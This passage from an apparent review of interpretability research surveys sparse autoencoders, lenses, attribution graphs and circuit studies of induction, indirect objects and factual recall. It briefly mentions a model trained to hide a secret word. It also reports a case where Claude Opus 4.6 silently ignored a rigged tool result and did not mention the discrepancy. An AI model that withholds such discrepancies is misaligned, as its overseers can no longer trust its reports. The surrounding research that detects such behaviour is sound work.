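| Two, at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| Three, at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because ReLU removes its negative matches with the other two. When two are active, each lowers the other's match by 0.5, so both are read as 0.5. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and all three are read as 0. Larger spaces allow much smaller overlaps, but these also add up if many features are active at once.

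The penalty on strengths causes a separate problem, called shrinkage. In the first row, an autoencoder free to choose the recovered strength $h$ would minimize $(2-h)^2 + \alpha h$, which gives $h = 2 - \alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ it reports 1.8 instead of 2. Gated sparse autoencoders reduce this by separating the decision whether a feature is active from the estimate of its strength. The primer's October 2024 revision added two other remedies:

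- TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ strongest features and drop the penalty altogether. Every token then gets exactly $k$ features, however simple or complicated it is, so a later version applies the limit across a batch of tokens.
- JumpReLU autoencoders set any value below a learned threshold to zero and leave larger ones unchanged. They penalize the number of active features and ignore their strength.

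None of these would fix the second row of the table if the encoder and decoder directions stayed the same, because they select which features to keep after the interference has occurred.

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how few features it uses per token and how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's output replaces the original vector. Gurnee found in 2024 that reconstruction errors change the model's predictions much more than random errors do. Barez and colleagues list several failure modes, including duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that differ from one training run to the next.

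### Tests against simpler methods

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two Gemma-2 models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published labels of autoencoder features, and had another language model write texts with and without each concept. Supervised methods got 144 training examples per concept. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gave each response separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

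| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The probes were among the best detectors but among the worst at steering, so a direction that separates texts well may not change what the model writes. Bad labels explain much of the autoencoders' poor detection score, since choosing the feature with training data raised it from 0.695 to 0.917, though this didn't improve steering. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the detection test was also fairly easy.

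*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compares autoencoder features with ordinary probing methods on 113 classification datasets, including under conditions that might favour the autoencoders, such as few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept should therefore start with a probe. Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for.

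Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied to the steering result in *Steering LLMs?*, choosing features differently. They ran Gemma-2 9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and matched autoencoder features to the tags users had given the posts. A feature active on many posts tagged "baseball" and few others got the label "baseball". They filtered out rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained below prompting.

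Jørgensen and Hansen credit the improvement to their way of selecting and labelling features. Simpler labels may have helped too, since prompting also improved with them, but they don't explain the whole improvement, because steering nearly caught up with prompting on how well the responses included the concept. The tests also differ in that AxBench starts from a list of concepts and requires a feature for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen start from the features that match a tag well. Their result shows that some autoencoder features steer effectively, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find an effective feature for it.

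Other evidence challenges the assumption that each feature has a single direction. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle. A line cannot represent this order, because the last day of the week has to be next to the first. On a circle, "two days after Saturday" is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, and interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circle for such sums. The primer's version of the linear hypothesis allows for this, because it is stated in terms of subspaces and a circle fits in a plane. However, a standard sparse autoencoder splits the circle into separate directions, so a researcher who inspects them one at a time could miss it.

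### From features to attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders describe a vector at one place in the model. They do not make it easy to follow how those features produce others later on, because the neurons of the next feed-forward block each combine many features in a non-linear way. Transcoders, a newer method, replace the block itself. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes in the block's input $x$ and learns to predict its output, minimizing

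$$\lVert \text{FFN}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert h(x)\rVert_1.$$

Each transcoder feature $u$ has a strength $h_u$ and adds $h_u d_u$ to the residual stream, where $d_u$ is its decoder direction. A later feature $v$ takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction $e_v$, so $u$ directly contributes $h_u\,(d_u\cdot e_v)$ to $v$ before $v$'s ReLU. For example, if $u$ has strength 2 and $d_u\cdot e_v$ is 0.3, $u$ contributes 0.6.

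An attribution graph collects these contributions for one prompt, with active features as nodes and contributions as edges. To include paths through attention heads, researchers fix the attention weights and normalization scales at their values for that prompt, which makes each head's output linear in its input. Cross-layer transcoders simplify the graph by letting a feature write to the feed-forward outputs of several layers.

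The graph describes the model with the substitute blocks in place, so researchers add nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce and test important edges by changing features in the original model. Because they hold the attention weights fixed, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to particular tokens.

### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

The logit lens needs no training. A researcher takes the vector $x^l$ at an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the last one:

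$$\text{logit lens}(x^l) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x^l)\,W_U\big).$$

For "Miles Davis plays the", the logit lens might rank "music" first halfway through the model and "trumpet" near the end. The method assumes that intermediate layers represent words in the same directions as the last layer, and it gives implausible results in some models. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix and offset for each layer, trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction.

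That training objective can hide the steps a researcher wants to see. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. Their Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change to the vector at layer $l$ affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

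$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(x^l) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x^l J_l)\,W_U\big).$$

Suppose the model stores "trumpet" along $(1, 0)$ at layer $l$, but the unembedding vector for "trumpet" is $(0, 1)$. The logit lens gives "trumpet" a score of 0. If the later layers, on average, add the first number to the second, then $J_l$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$, and the score before normalization is 1. If $J_l$ leaves every vector unchanged, the two lenses are identical.

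Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words the lens finds take part in the computation by swapping them. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps gave the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

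The same work includes an example where the lens shows a word that the task does not depend on. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and made it give Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

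This matters for a debate about whether multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before producing another language. Wendler and colleagues reported such a stage in 2024, after the logit lens showed English words in the middle layers of Llama 2 on prompts in other languages. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists it among the findings of earlier lenses. But a lens has to describe every vector as a ranking of tokens. If a model represents bigness in a way that belongs to no language, "big" may still rank first because English dominates the training data and its words lie nearest to that representation.

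The Jacobian lens provides stronger but inconclusive evidence. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced the directions for these words with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The directions therefore affect the answer, but they could represent language-neutral concepts whose nearest labels are English words.

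The Jacobian lens also captures only a small part of a vector, since its sparse combinations of word directions never account for more than 10% of the variation in the residual stream. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and it can identify only concepts that have a single token. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), no one yet knows why averaging over future positions produces meaningful tokens.

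### Descriptions in sentences

Patchscopes use a model to interpret a vector. A researcher saves a vector from one run and inserts it into a second run on a different prompt, which may be written to make the model repeat or describe whatever is at that position. The second run can also use a different model. The output of the second run serves as an interpretation of the vector outside its original context. *Patchscopes* (2024) presents the logit lens and several other methods as special cases of this procedure. The output depends on the second prompt as well as the vector, and the model may add plausible details that the vector does not contain.

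Later work trains language models to answer questions about internal vectors. This method is called LatentQA, and Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* builds on it. In one test, such a model identified a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never say. Training requires examples with known answers, so accuracy on other kinds of question is uncertain.

Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model together. One writes a description $s$ of a vector $x$, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training minimizes $\lVert x - \text{rebuilt}(s)\rVert_2^2$. Both copies are first trained on summaries of the text that produced the vectors, because otherwise the descriptions are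 nonsense. The finished systems recover 60–80% of the variation in the vectors.

A description can allow good reconstruction even if some of its sentences are false. The descriptions often include false details about the prompt, such as quotations that are not in it. Claims about general themes and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French hardly affects the reconstruction, which suggests that the two copies are not passing information through a hidden code.

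Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway through writing a couplet, the description indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into vectors, and steered the model with the difference between them. The couplet ended with the new rhyme about half the time.

In another case they checked a description with an attribution graph. Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the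 tool's result.

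## Which mechanisms does the primer report, and which have held up?

In its catalogue of mechanisms, the primer separates attention heads with an attention pattern that is easy to describe from those for which researchers also know what the head copies. A few entries from across the catalogue give an idea of the range:

| Part of the model | Example | What it does | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
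| Attention head | Successor head | Turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "one" into "two" | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 |
| Attention head | Copy suppression head | Lowers the logit of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat | GPT-2 small |
| Feed-forward block | Token frequency neuron | Makes common words more or less likely as a group | Several models |
| Residual stream | "Code error" feature | Responds to mistakes such as misnamed variables | Claude 3 Sonnet |
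| Several components | Greater-than circuit | Completes a span of years with a later year | GPT-2 small |

The primer describes most mechanisms in only a few sentences. It covers induction heads, the indirect object circuit and factual recall at greater length, and researchers have since tested all three. It has less on the causes of hallucination, where much of the progress came later.

### Induction heads

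An induction head continues a repeated pattern. After the sequence A B ... A, it makes B more likely, whatever A and B are. Suppose a text mentions "Miles Davis" and later reaches "Miles" again. Two heads in different layers help the model predict "Davis":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Davis" attends to "Miles". It adds the information that the preceding token was "Miles" to the residual stream at "Davis".
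2. In a later layer, the induction head works at the second "Miles". Its QK circuit looks for positions where the preceding token matches the current one, so it attends to "Davis".
3. Its OV circuit copies "Davis" to the current position, which raises the logit for "Davis".

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 in small models that had attention heads but no feed-forward blocks. Induction heads work on meaningless text, so they are easy to test for. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) repeated random sequences of 50 tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token that came after the current token's first occurrence. They found induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

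It is less certain what role these heads play in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from the prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major part in it, in large models as well as small ones. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, this gap grew at the point in training when induction heads appeared, and shrank when the researchers removed those heads.

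Function-vector heads are the main alternative to induction heads. Given the examples "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. Todd and colleagues showed in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that the outputs of a few heads encode the task. Adding these heads' average output to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. In GPT-J, some of these heads attend to the example answers, as induction heads would, but do not behave like induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens.

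Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads on 19 tasks, using ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Some heads scored highly as both types. When they left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that were not also induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

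Much of the conflict with the earlier work comes from the choice of measure. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters when measured by Olsson and colleagues' comparison of the 500th and 50th tokens. The newer comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them by their effect on answers to similar tasks but selected induction heads by their attention patterns on random text.

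Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when accuracy on the example-based tasks also began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had started as induction heads, and none later became induction heads. Learning to copy patterns may therefore help a model develop function-vector heads, although Yin and Steinhardt did not test this by removing induction heads during training.

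### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small handles the Mary-and-John task. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is the name that appears only once. Their circuit finds it as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads produce the same signal by attending to "went", the token after the first "John".
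2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" (S stands for subject) and copy this signal.
3. The signal changes what the name-mover heads, also at "to", look for. They avoid both occurrences of "John", attend to "Mary" and copy it, which raises Mary's logit.
4. Negative name-mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that they keep the model from being too confident, and later work identified them as copy suppression heads.

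The model uses the output of the induction heads in an unusual way here, as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues confirmed this by patching. They replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from a prompt where the repeated name was in a different place. This had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in output from a prompt with a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect.

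The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It includes backup heads that copy "Mary" only when the main name movers are missing. With average values in place of the other heads, the circuit gives "Mary" an average lead of 3.10 logits, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward blocks intact, and the model fails the task without them, so the explanation covers only part of the computation.

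The circuit also failed their hardest test. If it contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should affect both equally. For some sets of heads, the results differed by up to 3.09 logits, nearly the size of the original lead.

The 87% figure also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole components. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.96 using average values and 0.64 using values from another prompt.

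They also checked whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. With average values, it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of these prompts wrong, so the problem barely affects an average score. On new prompts, putting back some omitted heads at particular positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Adding random heads helped less. The model's errors therefore come largely from computations that the original circuit leaves out.

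Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried prompts where both names repeat. They added "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, or added that and a second sentence about Mary. A procedure that rules out repeated names should now fail, but GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time with one extra sentence. The table gives Mary's average lead over John in logits:

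| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model because the test removes the evidence that "Mary" is repeated too. Only the second "John" has a path to the circuit's duplicate-token heads, and the researchers replace the values on every other path with averages, so the circuit can only rule out "John". Connecting the extra occurrences of "Mary" to the same heads brought the circuit closer to the model's behaviour. This took 10 or 20 more connections but no new heads.

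The heads' roles have therefore held up better than the three-step procedure (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other). Nainani and colleagues found that the order of the names also affects the result, and one early head often favours whichever name comes first.

### Factual recall

For the prompt "LeBron James plays the sport of", the primer combines several studies into one account of how a model produces "basketball". In 2022 and 2023, Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues used interventions on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, to locate the main stages:

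1. Early attention heads combine the parts of the name at its last token, "James". Feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers then add facts about him to the residual stream there, a step called subject enrichment.
2. Other early heads carry information about the relation, "plays the sport of", to the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers extract the relevant attribute from "James" and copy it to the last position.

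Nanda and colleagues studied the first stage using athletes' names. They found that a linear probe could read the athlete's sport from the enriched vector, so a later head needs only a linear operation to extract it.

In the last stage, the answer can emerge from heads that each do only part of the work. Chughtai and colleagues found subject heads, which promote facts about the person whatever the question, and relation heads, which promote possible answers whoever the person is. Mixed heads depend on both. With invented numbers, and leaving out the mixed heads, the contributions to three logits might be:

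| | basketball | Lakers | football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither group singles out "basketball", but their sum does. If these were the only possible tokens, its probability would be 0.79.

Later evidence supports the broad outline. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar circuit in Gemma 2 2B and 9B for films, songs, cities and basketball players. The primer also reports a similar division between lower and upper layers in Mamba, a type of language model without attention. The last stage varies more. When a model names a country's capital, attention may supply only the country, such as "Poland", which a feed-forward block then turns into "Warsaw".

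Recall also competes with information in the prompt. If the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital, some heads promote "London" and others promote the memorized "Warsaw". Strengthening either group makes its answer more likely.

This account suggested a way to correct facts. Meng and colleagues located a feed-forward block that mattered for recalling a fact and changed its weights so that the subject's name retrieved a different attribute. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit, and that edits elsewhere could work just as well. One likely reason is that an edit only has to add enough of the new answer to the residual stream to outweigh the old one, which many layers can do. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact there. Editing can also make a model lose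 other knowledge or perform worse on other tasks.

### Hallucination

The primer describes probes that predict whether an answer is true and directions that make answers more truthful, but it calls the mechanisms behind hallucination "largely unexplained". A month after its last revision, Ferrando and colleagues reported part of an explanation, which is that a model has to detect whether it has any information about something before it recalls a fact about it.

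They asked Gemma 2 models about players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group and not the other, and kept those that separated the groups for all four types. One feature for known entities responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another, for unknown entities, responded to the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers.

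Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature led the model to invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it had learned to refuse, so chat training seems to have used an existing signal.

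The features also affect recall. Later heads that extract facts attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature at a famous name reduced this attention, which would make the facts harder to retrieve.

These interventions were strong, at about twice the length of the residual stream vector, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A model can also recognize an entity without knowing the fact in question. A separate feature tracked uncertainty about the answer, but only moderately well: it would rank a right and a wrong answer correctly about 73% of the time.

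In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to give a related account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features, the model made up an answer about Batkin. The same mechanism can also fail without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he had not written. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall his papers.

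Both accounts describe a model that recognizes a name but lacks the fact. They do not cover other hallucinations, such as errors in a long calculation or false statements learned from training data.

### Attention sinks and shared neurons

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head must always attend to some token. When a head has nothing useful to copy, it often puts most of its attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The vector it copies from that token is very short, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Even so, models that process long texts in a moving window perform worse if the window drops the first token. In Llama 2, early feed-forward blocks write a signal at the first token that later heads seem to use to identify it.

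Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that control how much a head uses the sink. These were among the 1–5% of neurons that responded to the same inputs in several GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. The other neurons had no close match, but the models may still have learned the same features, because each model can store a feature across a different combination of neurons.

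### How far the mechanisms generalize

The most detailed circuits in the primer come from small models. Researchers found the indirect object circuit, the greater-than circuit and copy suppression in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The work on factual recall used models with a few billion parameters. The primer's main evidence from a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, concerns features rather than complete circuits.

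Some mechanisms recur in larger models. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues found consistent indirect object circuits across Pythia models of different sizes, and successor heads occur in several model families. But in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer attended to neither name. Function-vector heads are clearer evidence that findings from small models may not hold in larger ones. They become more important as models grow, and someone who studied only the smallest model would have rated them about equal to induction heads.

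Circuits seem fairly stable under fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly improved how well the existing components represented the relevant information, without giving them new roles. Merullo and colleagues found that the same attention heads can take part in circuits for different tasks. Tasks that share components don't necessarily share a procedure, because some feed-forward blocks are important for nearly everything a model does.

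How similar a model's circuits appear across languages depends on how closely researchers examine them. The primer reports identical circuits for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the indirect object task in four languages and also examined the information that determines where each attention head attends. The languages shared components, but this information was often specific to one language.

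The circuit found for a task also depends on how the task is phrased. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2's indirect object circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M depended on smaller changes in wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that different sentence templates activated different circuits on three tasks. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They argue that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task, since there are unlimited ways to phrase it.

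Some of this variation comes from the instability of the search methods. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), two circuits found from different random samples of the same prompts shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Makou and colleagues found that different-looking circuits for copying did the same computation. They got a similar result for subject–verb agreement, though they varied only how common the words were, not the sentence structure. They also showed that their tests could detect a real difference, using small models they had trained to follow two separate rules.
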